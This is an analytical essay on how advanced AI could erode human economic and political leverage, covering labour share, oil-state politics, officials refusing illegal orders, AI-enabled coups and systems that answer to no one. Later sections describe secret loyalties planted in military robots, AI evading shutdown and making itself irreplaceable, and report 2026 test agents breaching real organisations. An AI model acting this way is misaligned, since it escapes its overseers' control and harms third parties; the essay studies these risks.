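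Such limits would be hard to maintain. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that let AI systems decide. They point out that a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay social security contributions for human workers and obey minimum wage and safety laws, while few comparable rules apply to AI. A country that protected its workers would face the same pressure from countries that didn't.

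Restrepo argues that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch, but he treats whether it would be worth the cost as a separate question. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether you would still insist on seeing a person. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because a machine provided it. In these examples, people mainly want a result. When they want to watch or meet another person, they may care less about whether a machine would do better. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s, but people still pay to watch human champions. Restrepo thinks humans may keep doing the work in hospitality, live performance and entertainment, because it could take a lot of computing to replicate and growth may not depend on it.

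These jobs would provide income, but most would give workers little leverage. A chess player, for example, depends on an audience with money to spend. If most people earned their living by entertaining or advising one another, they would still need food, land and electricity from the machine economy, and could offer its owners only services those owners enjoyed. Judges and lawmakers, however, make decisions that bind other people, so reserving those jobs for humans would directly preserve some human power. Korinek and Suh warn that this may become hard to defend if AI judges prove fairer.

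People would have much more leverage if AI remained unable to do something essential. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, accept that labour's share of income could then rise, because people would spend more of their money on whatever still required a human as everything else became cheap. But only a few workers might benefit. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group earns ever higher wages while automation devalues everyone else's work.

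For now, manual work is the most obvious thing AI can't fully do. Software that did every office job would take away a programmer's bargaining power but not an electrician's. It might even strengthen the electrician's position, since data centres need wiring, until enough former programmers retrained as electricians. Korinek and Suh simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse early on and start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. That recovery depends on robots still being unable to do the remaining tasks by then.

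Robots would also need materials, energy and maintenance. An hour of translation by AI might cost $2 and an hour of plumbing by robot $30, so people could stay competitive with human-level AI in many physical jobs for years. With superhuman AI, the cost of working with people would matter more. If a system could finish a person's daily work in a few seconds, a firm might lose more by waiting for her than it saved by hiring her.

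### What the labour market shows so far

Labour's share of US output has been less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. They put it at around 60% for over a century, but Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The disagreement partly reflects the choice of data and dates, since Autor and Kausik put the average decline between 1954 and 2019 at only about 0.1% a year. The Bureau's measure for the non-farm business sector fell further, to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

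Most of this fall came before current AI systems existed. Autor and Kausik list other explanations, including older technology, globalisation, dominant companies, weaker unions and an ageing population. In the eleven other rich countries they studied, labour's share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021.

Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If a worker produces $100 an hour and receives 60%, she earns $60. If automation raises her output to $150 and cuts her share to 50%, she earns $75. Autor and Kausik estimate that this has happened in the United States, and that the declining share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They expect a further decline to raise average wages in all twelve countries.

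They also prove that, under certain conditions, wages for a given amount of capital per worker peak at one labour share, below which further automation lowers them. Their estimates come from economies where labour received more than half of income, so they are little guide to an economy where it received 5%. If the share falls because dominant companies are charging more, rather than because of new technology, workers are simply worse off.

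How easily machines replace people matters too. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity between AI and labour is above 1, but wages still rise as long as it is below 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α is a third, any elasticity between 1 and 3 gives rising wages and a falling share, so workers could be getting richer while the economy came to depend on them less.

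The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In 2025 they found that, since late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown.

AI may explain much of this gap, but interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The steady employment of experienced workers is also hard to interpret. AI may complement their skills for decades, or it may just not have those skills yet. In Restrepo's model, workers whose tasks computers can't yet do may earn a large premium, which disappears when the last of those tasks becomes automatable. Just before that point, their high wages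 would look the same as wages that were going to last.

### Whether owners would keep their share

If wages shrank to a small part of income, most of the rest would go to the owners of computers, robots, land and companies. All of these owners are currently people or organizations that people control, because the law does not allow an AI system to own property. Humanity might then live as shareholders, like a much larger landed class, though several arguments suggest that it could not do so for long.

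The assets that are valuable in an AI economy may differ from those that are valuable today. English landowners entered the industrial age with most of the country's wealth, but much of the new wealth came from factories and railways that other people built. Trammell and Patel observe that housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and that a cheap house contributes almost nothing to making computers or robots. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all.

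A saver who wants to own a small share of everything can use an index fund for companies listed on a stock exchange, but much of the growth in a changing economy comes from new firms that the public can't yet invest in. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of ideas and software, which outsiders find hard to value. Only large investors can afford to investigate such firms.

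Even small transfers of wealth from people to AI systems would add up. Suppose AI systems could own property in some form, and a tenth of the human share of wealth passed to them each time the economy doubled in size. After seven doublings, people would own 48% of all wealth. This would take about 245 years at 2% growth, but about 29 years at the 18% growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations. If only a hundredth passed to AI systems each time, the human share would take 69 doublings to halve. The result therefore depends heavily on the rate of transfer, which nobody has measured.

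Owners could also lose control before they lost their property. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to take over decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, and to work too quickly and on too large a scale for people to oversee. A shareholder might still receive dividends while having no real influence over what the company did.

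Most of these arguments would be much weaker if AI systems reliably served their owners. Old owners lost ground because the people who built and ran the new businesses were working for themselves. With loyal AI systems, someone who owned 5% of the machines would also have the service of 5% of the managers, inventors and investment advisers. She would not need to understand the new industries, because her advisers would understand them as well as anyone else's did. But the systems would have to pursue their owners' interests even when the owners couldn't check their work. Owners might have a chance to catch mistakes by human-level systems, but superhuman ones would have to be trustworthy from the start.

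Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay implies that people who are already rich could do even better than before. It revives the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital soon lost value without workers to use it, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. But robots could use the hammers themselves, so owners of capital could keep accumulating it without lowering their own returns, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. Founders have often displaced old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once entrepreneurs are machines that investors own.

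On this view, almost everything would eventually belong to those who started rich and saved the most, because small differences in saving compound. Suppose two people begin with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 9% a year while the other grows by 7% because its owner spends more. After a century, the bigger spender owns about 14% of their combined wealth. People have to spend some of their money on necessities and usually want to spend more on enjoyment. If AI systems could own wealth and reinvested nearly all of it, they could overtake human owners without cheating anyone.

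Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's rising share of income need not reach 100%. Investors stop adding machines once the return no longer covers wear, obsolescence and the 3% to 5% a year they might want for tying up their money. Rapid progress raises the return they need because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If investors want 4%, a $100 machine that loses $10 of its value each year must earn $14 a year, while one that loses $40 must earn $44. Capital might therefore stop growing when its share reached 60% or 70%, and workers would still matter.

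Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed resource supports part of this objection, since capital stops growing and labour keeps a positive share of income. But Albrecht also thinks that labour would become worthless, with a zero share of income, if machines were perfect substitutes for people, and this does not follow in Korinek and Suh's main model. In that model, with 4.6 units of capital per worker, workers would still receive about 18% of income after full automation, and their share would approach zero only as machines multiplied.

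Workers' leverage depends less on labour's exact share of income than on whether anyone still needs them. In Albrecht's middle case, machines do some work poorly, so a strike could still hurt employers. But if machines could do everything, employers could manage without people whether labour received 18% of income or 1%.

Countries whose people had neither scarce skills nor much capital would be worst off. Poor countries have caught up partly by combining imported machines with plentiful workers. Trammell and Patel cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2021 that this stops working when machines can replace the workers. Some countries might still have minerals or cheap energy to sell, but the others would have to rely on whatever capital they already owned.

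thezvi complains in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, that economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One assumption behind much of this debate is that shareholders' claims will remain enforceable. A shareholder can't take possession of a data centre if its managers stop paying her. She needs a court to rule in her favour and officials to carry out the ruling, so her power as an owner depends on whoever commands them.

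## Whether AI would end rulers' dependence on the people they rule

Officials who enforce a shareholder's claims answer to a government, and every government so far has needed many taxpayers, soldiers and officials. It has also needed most of the population not to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that these needs have done more than elections to make states serve their citizens. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for money, work and military service. If AI met all these needs, a government could keep its parliament and courts but lose most of its practical reasons to obey them.

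### Taxes and oil

Charles I of England ruled without a parliament from 1629 until 1640, when he had to summon one because he needed money to fight the Scots. Parliament used the opportunity to limit his powers. Oil-rich states offer a rough test of what happens when rulers don't have to ask their people for money.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes the income of these rentier states as payments from foreigners for something that few of their people help to produce. Such states need little tax, so their people have less reason to demand a say. The government can also spend the income on stronger security forces.

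Ross tested this with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He compared each state's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, earlier scores and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Relying on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products did not lower the score. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments less money.

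Taxes explain only part of oil's estimated effect on democracy. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced that effect by just 17%. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when Ross measured democracy two or three years later instead of one.

A bigger problem is that oil states may differ from other states in ways that are hard to measure. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect once he controlled for each country's lasting characteristics. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo did the same with data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil hindered democracy. They also followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and judged that at most eight might have suffered politically.

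Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that most of those years could not show an effect. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it. Lall also found a negative effect after the nationalisations when he used statistical methods to fill in missing data.

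The title of Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) suggests another possible explanation for the timing. Foreign pressure for democracy grew as the Cold War ended, and oil may have helped rulers resist that pressure rather than pressure from taxpayers.

Better evidence comes from countries whose oil began to run out. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries for 20 years after their production peaked. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, and protests increased but repression did not. Something else could have caused the rise in democracy scores, but it would have had to coincide with peaks that came at different times in different countries.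 Even after their peaks, these countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

Oil has not had this effect everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours. He argues that rich people have less to fear from voters when a government can spend oil money instead of taxing them. Ross also saw no discernible harm from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. Oil therefore seems to help many autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

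### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI would put every government in the position of an oil state. In their view, powerful organisations look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI did the work, governments would get most of their money from the companies that owned it, and so would gain very little by paying for schools or hospitals.

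Governments are still far from this position. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, whereas oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it could also replace the people who run the government and the army. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

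AI also differs from oil in who owns it, a difference Drago and Laine emphasize less. Oil in the ground usually belongs to the state, while AI systems belong mostly to companies. A government that relied on taxes from those companies would need their owners' cooperation, and the owners could demand a say in return, as English landowners once did. This might preserve limits on the government, but it would do little for people who don't own AI companies.

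Even among autocracies, oil money has had very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers share the money when they fear revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, which may be part of the reason his subjects got clinics. Drago and Laine doubt that a ruler with advanced AI would have as much to fear.

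Norway is the most hopeful case. It has saved its oil money in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden cautions that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest and capable officials when it found oil. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *The Intelligence Curse*, objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes.

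Norway's government also never stopped needing its people. Oil provides only about 30% of its revenue, Norwegians run the ministries, and both men and women are liable for military service. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but not that it could survive if the state did not need its people.

Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income from the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would protect people from the economy by making them more dependent on the state. Governments today lose revenue if they ruin their taxpayers, but they would save money if they stopped paying people who produced nothing.

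### Soldiers

Governments that needed large armies sometimes gave soldiers political rights in return. Sweden introduced conscription in 1901. Reformers campaigned under the slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote", and nearly all men gained the vote for the lower house in 1909. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to men of 19 who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote.

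*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) found some evidence that wars led European countries to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938. But military service did not guarantee political rights. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history and no free elections. Black Americans fought in both world wars while Southern states kept most of them from voting.

Soldiers have also limited rulers by refusing to shoot. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police changed sides, although soldiers may also desert because they see that a ruler is about to fall.

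The Arab uprisings of 2011 followed this pattern. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, point out that rulers fell in Tunisia and Egypt, where soldiers did not use force against the crowds, and kept power in Bahrain and Syria, where soldiers did. Bahrain's rulers had recruited many of their police and soldiers abroad and also had help from Saudi troops. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until late 2024, when his army largely stopped fighting.

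Kulveit and colleagues describe two checks on governments that autonomous weapons could remove. A government can't treat its soldiers' families too badly, and soldiers can question or refuse an order. Rulers have long tried to escape both checks by relying on outsiders. The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families and trained them as an elite corps, the janissaries, but the janissaries went on to depose several sultans. Weapons that reliably obeyed would have no families or ambitions that could turn them against a ruler.

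So far, though, even the armies that use automation most still need soldiers. Russia and Ukraine have sent millions of drones into battle, but both have struggled to find enough infantry. Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024. Drones can destroy a vehicle or watch a road, but people still have to hold trenches, search houses and guard prisoners. People also build, repair and supply the drones.

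Staying in power at home may require far less than fighting a war. If drones let 5,000 loyal men do the work of 50,000, a ruler can choose the 5,000 carefully and pay them well. He would still depend on them, and they might seize power themselves, but ordinary families would no longer supply most of his troops.

### Officials who refuse unlawful orders

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and a special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Within three hours of the declaration, the lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the vote had been possible partly because the soldiers and police were passive.

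Dragu and Polborn use a model to explain why foot-dragging of this kind can restrain a ruler. The ruler chooses a legal or illegal policy, and many administrators each decide how much effort to put into it. If he loses power, a new government may dismiss or prosecute those who carried out illegal orders, with heavier penalties likely for those who did more. Greece prosecuted police and soldiers within two years of its dictatorship's fall in 1974. Courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than 20 years after military rule ended.

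An administrator with an illegal order increases her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it gained her:

Π′(e) = T(ē) × K′(e)

Here e is an administrator's own effort and ē is the average effort of all administrators. Π′(e) is her reward for a little more effort, K′(e) is the extra penalty she faces for it if someone holds her to account, and T(ē) is the chance that someone will. That chance falls as average effort rises, because a ruler whose officials work hard for him is more likely to survive. Each administrator's best choice of effort therefore depends on how much effort she expects from the others.

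In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, administrators put an effort of 2 into any legal order. An illegal order can have either of two stable results.

| What administrators expect of one another | Effort on an illegal order | Chance of being held to account | Policy the ruler would give up to stay within the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 1.88 | about 3% | 0.12 |
| Foot-dragging | 0.59 | about 84% | 1.41 |

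The last column assumes that the ruler values a unit of effort as much as a unit of movement towards the policy he wants. He will accept a much larger compromise when he expects foot-dragging, even though the law and the penalties do not change. A well-known rule, such as a ban on torture, can make foot-dragging more likely because each official knows that the others also recognise an order to break it as illegal.

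AI systems would have no careers to lose and no fear of prison. If they did all the work and always obeyed, they would carry out illegal orders with full effort, and the ruler would have nothing to gain by compromising.

He could also escape the restraint long before that. Suppose AI systems do some of the work and put an effort of 2 into every order. The ruler is then more likely to survive, which makes it safer for human officials to cooperate too. With Dragu and Polborn's numbers, the foot-dragging result disappears once AI does about 12% of the work, and the human officials doing the other 88% put almost full effort into illegal orders. The numbers are only illustrative, so the exact threshold means little, but the example shows that a ruler might stop fearing his officials' refusal without replacing most of them.

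Conversely, if the AI systems doing that 12% refused every illegal order, the cooperative result would disappear instead, because the ruler would be weaker and human officials would have more to fear from obeying him. The effect of automation on the rule of law therefore depends heavily on how the systems respond to illegal orders and on who can change that response.

Human officials are not always a good safeguard. Some take bribes or favour their friends, and some have carried out terrible orders. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government might be less corrupt, but they worry that governments would find the greater control it offers very hard to resist, especially if rival states had already automated.

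### The threat of revolt

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites gave poorer people the vote to avoid revolution. They argued that a promise to keep paying people to stay quiet instead would not have been credible, because people can seldom organise a revolution and the elites could stop paying as soon as the danger had passed.

Suppose the poor normally receive 4 a year and could revolt in about one year in five. A revolution would give them 6 a year from then on. The elite could pay them an extra 3 in years when they could revolt, but if it pays only in those years, the poor can expect an average of 4.6 and would do better to revolt. If the poor have the vote, they can secure the extra 3 every year, so they receive 7 and have no reason to revolt.

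In this account, a permanent threat of revolt is less likely to lead to democracy than an occasional one. If the poor could revolt in any year, the elite would have to pay them every year, so the poor would receive 7 without the vote.

The theory is hard to test by comparing a country's reforms with its own unrest, because a dispute over reform can itself cause riots. Aidt and Jensen instead used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government would feel. In two samples of European countries, they found robust evidence that such threats led to wider voting rights. An earlier version of *Workers of the world, unite!* also reported little support for modernisation theory, which explains democracy by economic and social development. But a neighbouring revolution can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, so the results do not show that fear alone led to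 wider voting rights.

Party competition may explain some reforms better. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli, a leader of Britain's minority Conservative government, accepted a bill that roughly doubled the electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. He may also have feared unrest, since crowds demanding reform had torn down the railings of Hyde Park the year before. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico suggested in 2004 that many in the British elite wanted more voters because politicians would then have to provide public goods, such as clean water, instead of favours for a few.

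AI could remove the threat of revolution by making revolts easier to detect and defeat. In the example, if a revolt had only a one in ten chance of success and a failed one left the poor with 2, revolting would be worth an average of 2.4 a year, so the poor would accept 4 without the vote. An elite that had already extended the vote would also have less to fear from taking it away.

Surveillance has failed to save governments before. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants in a country of 16 million. It knew a great deal about the opposition, but when some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on 9 October, the authorities did not use force. AI could read far more messages than the Stasi did, but a government would still need people willing to stop a march, or machines that could.

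Parties might also keep competing for voters even if nobody feared a revolution. But this would require the losing party to give up power, including control of any automated police and army.

### What governments had automated by October 2026

Governments have used AI mainly to help officials collect taxes and watch people, rather than to replace officials or taxpayers. Britain's tax authority has used a system called Connect since 2010 to compare tax returns with other financial records. In 2023 the US tax agency announced that it would use AI to choose large partnerships to audit. The US government still depends on individual taxpayers, as personal income and payroll taxes provided about 84% of federal revenue in 2024.

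China has gone further than most countries in automating surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Yet protests against Covid restrictions spread to several Chinese cities in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

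Software has already influenced decisions about people's income. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring program to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. Officials deferred to the program instead of correcting it, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In September 2025 Albania named an AI system, Diella, its minister for public procurement, although the prime minister remained responsible for the system.

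Some Ukrainian drones can steer themselves towards a target after jamming cuts off their pilot. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The army replied that its analysts examined targets independently. If the report is right, a human can remain formally in charge while exercising very little judgement.

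No government can yet do without any of the four things that rulers have needed from people, though some are closer to being replaceable than others.

| What rulers need | What human-level software could do | What would still require robots or superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | produce much of the income that office workers now earn | robots to farm, build and maintain power supplies without people |
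| Soldiers | fly drones, plan operations and analyse intelligence | robots to hold ground, guard prisoners and repair weapons |
| Officials | assess claims, draft laws and keep records | robots to inspect and arrest; superhuman AI to run a state too complex for people to follow |
| No revolt | read messages, identify organisers and write propaganda | robots to control crowds; superhuman AI to stop nearly every revolt before it begins |

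Rulers with human-level software might therefore no longer need most of their clerks and informants but still depend on builders and infantry. If officials lost the power to refuse orders before workers and soldiers did, a ruler could break the law more easily, but the workers and soldiers he still needed could retaliate.

### Could AI strengthen citizens?

People could also use AI against their governments. Volunteers in Brazil built a program called Rosie, which from 2016 checked lawmakers' expense claims and publicly flagged suspicious ones. Some lawmakers repaid the money. A cheap AI lawyer could help a tenant challenge an eviction or a journalist read 10,000 pages of contracts. In Weingast's model of a ruler and two groups, such tools might help each group recognise a violation and see that the other was ready to resist.

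But Rosie had an effect because lawmakers cared about their reputations and needed votes. Better information helps people use leverage they already have, but it doesn't give a government a new reason to need them. The government might also have larger data centres, access to more records and the power to shut down a rival system.

Owning computing power might help citizens more than having information. If a state had to obtain its computing power from millions of households, it would have to bargain with them much as it does with taxpayers. If it used a few large data centres instead, it would only have to bargain with their owners or seize them. With superhuman AI, citizens would also need systems that were loyal to them and roughly as capable as the state's.

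### Would votes and courts still bind the government?

Court rulings and election results need people to carry them out. In 1788 the American statesman Alexander Hamilton wrote that the judiciary controlled neither the army nor public money. If a leader alone controlled the machines that enforced the law and counted the votes, he could ignore a ruling or an election without persuading anyone to help.

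Some leaders would obey anyway because they believed in the law or wanted to be remembered well. Rivals within the ruling group might also prefer an election to a fight, as long as each controlled enough force to make fighting dangerous. Neither reason depends on the rest of the population, and the rivals could just as easily settle their disputes among themselves without a public vote.

A country could try to protect its elections by building legal limits into its police and military AI while its citizens still had leverage. Police robots might act only on a valid warrant, or an automated army might obey a president only until his term ended. A president who wanted to disable these limits would need help from the people who maintained the systems. With human-level AI, there might still be enough of those people to stop him by refusing, and outside experts could check their work. Superhuman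 systems might maintain themselves, and people might be unable to tell whether the limits still worked.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe how votes could lose their effect without anyone breaking the law. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens might then need AI to understand the resulting laws, and oversight boards might need it to review them. Elections would still decide who held office, but if the winners could not understand the AI's advice, a change of government might make very little difference to policy.

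## Who would hold power instead, and whether the loss could be reversed

If governments and employers stopped needing most people, power might pass to a small group who controlled the AI systems, to a few states that dominated the rest, or to AI systems that no one controlled. Only the last would be general disempowerment in the strict sense, though a shop worker might notice little difference between the three. In the other two, some people would still hold power, and everyone else could try to persuade, divide or outlive them.

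### A small group that commands AI

Seizing power has always taken many helpers. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted a KGB special forces unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people, or just one, do without such helpers, even in an established democracy. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass the army's tests and serve normally until he told them to act. Or a few insiders could keep the best systems for themselves and use the systems' superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until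 nobody could stop them.

Replacing soldiers requires capable robots, or at least an army that depends on AI to carry out orders. Insiders with exclusive access to advanced AI would need a large lead over rivals, who could otherwise use similar systems to expose or resist them. Secret loyalties would be hard to hide while human engineers built the systems, but a leader whose AI did the engineering might need very few accomplices. These conditions show which kinds of automation would remove the obstacle that stopped the Soviet plotters, but not that a coup is likely.

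Power could also become concentrated in a few hands without anyone plotting it. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes one way this might happen, as a tail risk, meaning an improbable but very bad outcome. In this scenario, the American government tries to stay ahead of China by exempting AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. It then helps to finance them, shields them from competition and guards their secrets, until the companies and the state are hard to tell apart.

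The AI companies can then charge their customers much more. Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million. Once the staff have gone, the AI company can raise its price to almost $10 million before hiring people again becomes cheaper, and higher still if those people are hard to find. This works only if the leading AI companies don't undercut one another, which is why Carvalho thinks competition policy is so important. The companies could also punish a critic by cutting off access or supplying a worse version without saying so.

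Much of this would not happen if AI were cheap, because no company could threaten to withhold systems that anyone could run. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched leading American ones and reportedly cost $5.58 million to train, although that figure excluded earlier research. Carvalho replies that profits might move to whoever sells the most popular applications, much as Google and Amazon gained more from the internet than the makers of network equipment did. Governments might also restrict powerful models for security reasons. More importantly, he thinks elites would stop needing workers however many AI companies there were. Cheap AI might therefore spread power among firms without returning any to their former workers.

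### A few states that dominate the rest

Private investors put $335 billion into AI in the United States between 2013 and 2023, and $104 billion in China, according to figures Carvalho cites. Britain came third with $22 billion. If advanced AI remains expensive, most countries will have to rent it from American or Chinese companies.

A country that had handed its office work to American systems could lose much of its workforce overnight if the United States cut it off, which Carvalho compares to a strike. The country would also find it hard to tax the American companies, since they could report little profit there by charging their local branches to use patents held in a tax haven. He expects America's allies to depend on it for defence even more than they do now, and developing countries to have very little to bargain with apart from rare minerals.

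Minerals can give a country leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than 70% of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 to raise the price, which had more than doubled by the end of the year. The Netherlands has leverage through technology, because a Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. But a country can use such an advantage only if stronger states choose to buy rather than take, and Georgia's settlers took gold from Cherokee land without offering to buy it.

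Rivalry between the leading states would help smaller ones. When the United States withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union, which later paid for much of it. A government that could choose between American and Chinese AI might bargain in the same way. It would lose this advantage if one of the two states pulled far ahead or if they agreed to divide the world between them.

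Older empires also needed the people they ruled. In the early 1930s, well under 200,000 British people lived in India among some 350 million Indians, who staffed most of the army, police and railways. Gandhi's campaigns of non-cooperation exploited that dependence. An empire with automated police and clerks would have much less to fear from such campaigns.

If a few states dominated the others but their own citizens kept their leverage, disempowerment would still be local, even though it might affect most of the world. If those states' governments no longer needed their citizens either, power would again belong to a small group.

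### AI systems that answer to no one

A dictator or a dominant state would gain little from AI that ignored their orders. Kulveit and colleagues think power could still pass to AI systems, because competition rewards people for handing control to them.

Suppose two firms start out the same size. One has people check its AI systems' decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other lets the systems decide and grows by 20%. The second firm is 2.4 times as large as the first after ten years and 5.7 times as large after twenty. AI could come to run the economy this way without anyone deciding that it should, because investors only have to prefer the firm that grows faster.

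Delegating can also put a firm at a competitive disadvantage. If the second firm lost half its value in a disaster every five years, it would grow by less than 5% a year on average and fall behind. But competition gives owners a reason to correct only the failures that cost them money, and a system that slowly made itself impossible to replace might appear to run the firm very well.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose control even if every system did what its owner asked. They cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies because those are faster. Eventually these companies supply one another with everything they need and no longer depend on people for production or sales.

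This would be general disempowerment in the strict sense only if the owners could not regain control even by acting together. If each system still obeys its owner, the owners are in the position of countries in an arms race, where none dares to stop alone but all could agree to stop together. They would lose that option if the systems ignored even a joint order to stop, or if people relied on them so completely for food and electricity that they could not risk giving one.

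At that point, ownership would mean little, because the courts and police that enforce it might depend on similar systems. The plotters of a coup could lose control in the same way. If they had dismissed every human soldier and official, nobody would be left to restrain the machines that had put them in power.

In 2026, several developers briefly lost control of their own systems. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned only afterwards that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

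These cases show that a developer may not know at the time what its systems are doing, but they are very weak evidence about society as a whole. The systems were taking hacking tests, so people had asked them to do something close to what they did. The systems had no customers, property or police of their own, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it knew. For people to lose control of an economy, systems would have to keep what they had gained after people tried to take it back.

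### Telling the outcomes apart

The most direct test is whose order to stop the most capable systems would obey.

| Outcome | Whose order would work | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A small group commands AI | that group's | one office controls the best systems, rules on misuse exempt its leaders, and outsiders can't inspect anything |
| A few states dominate | those states' governments' | other countries can't build or buy comparable systems, and change their laws to keep access |
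| AI answers to no one | nobody's | systems evade shutdown, control their own money, and build and repair their own hardware |

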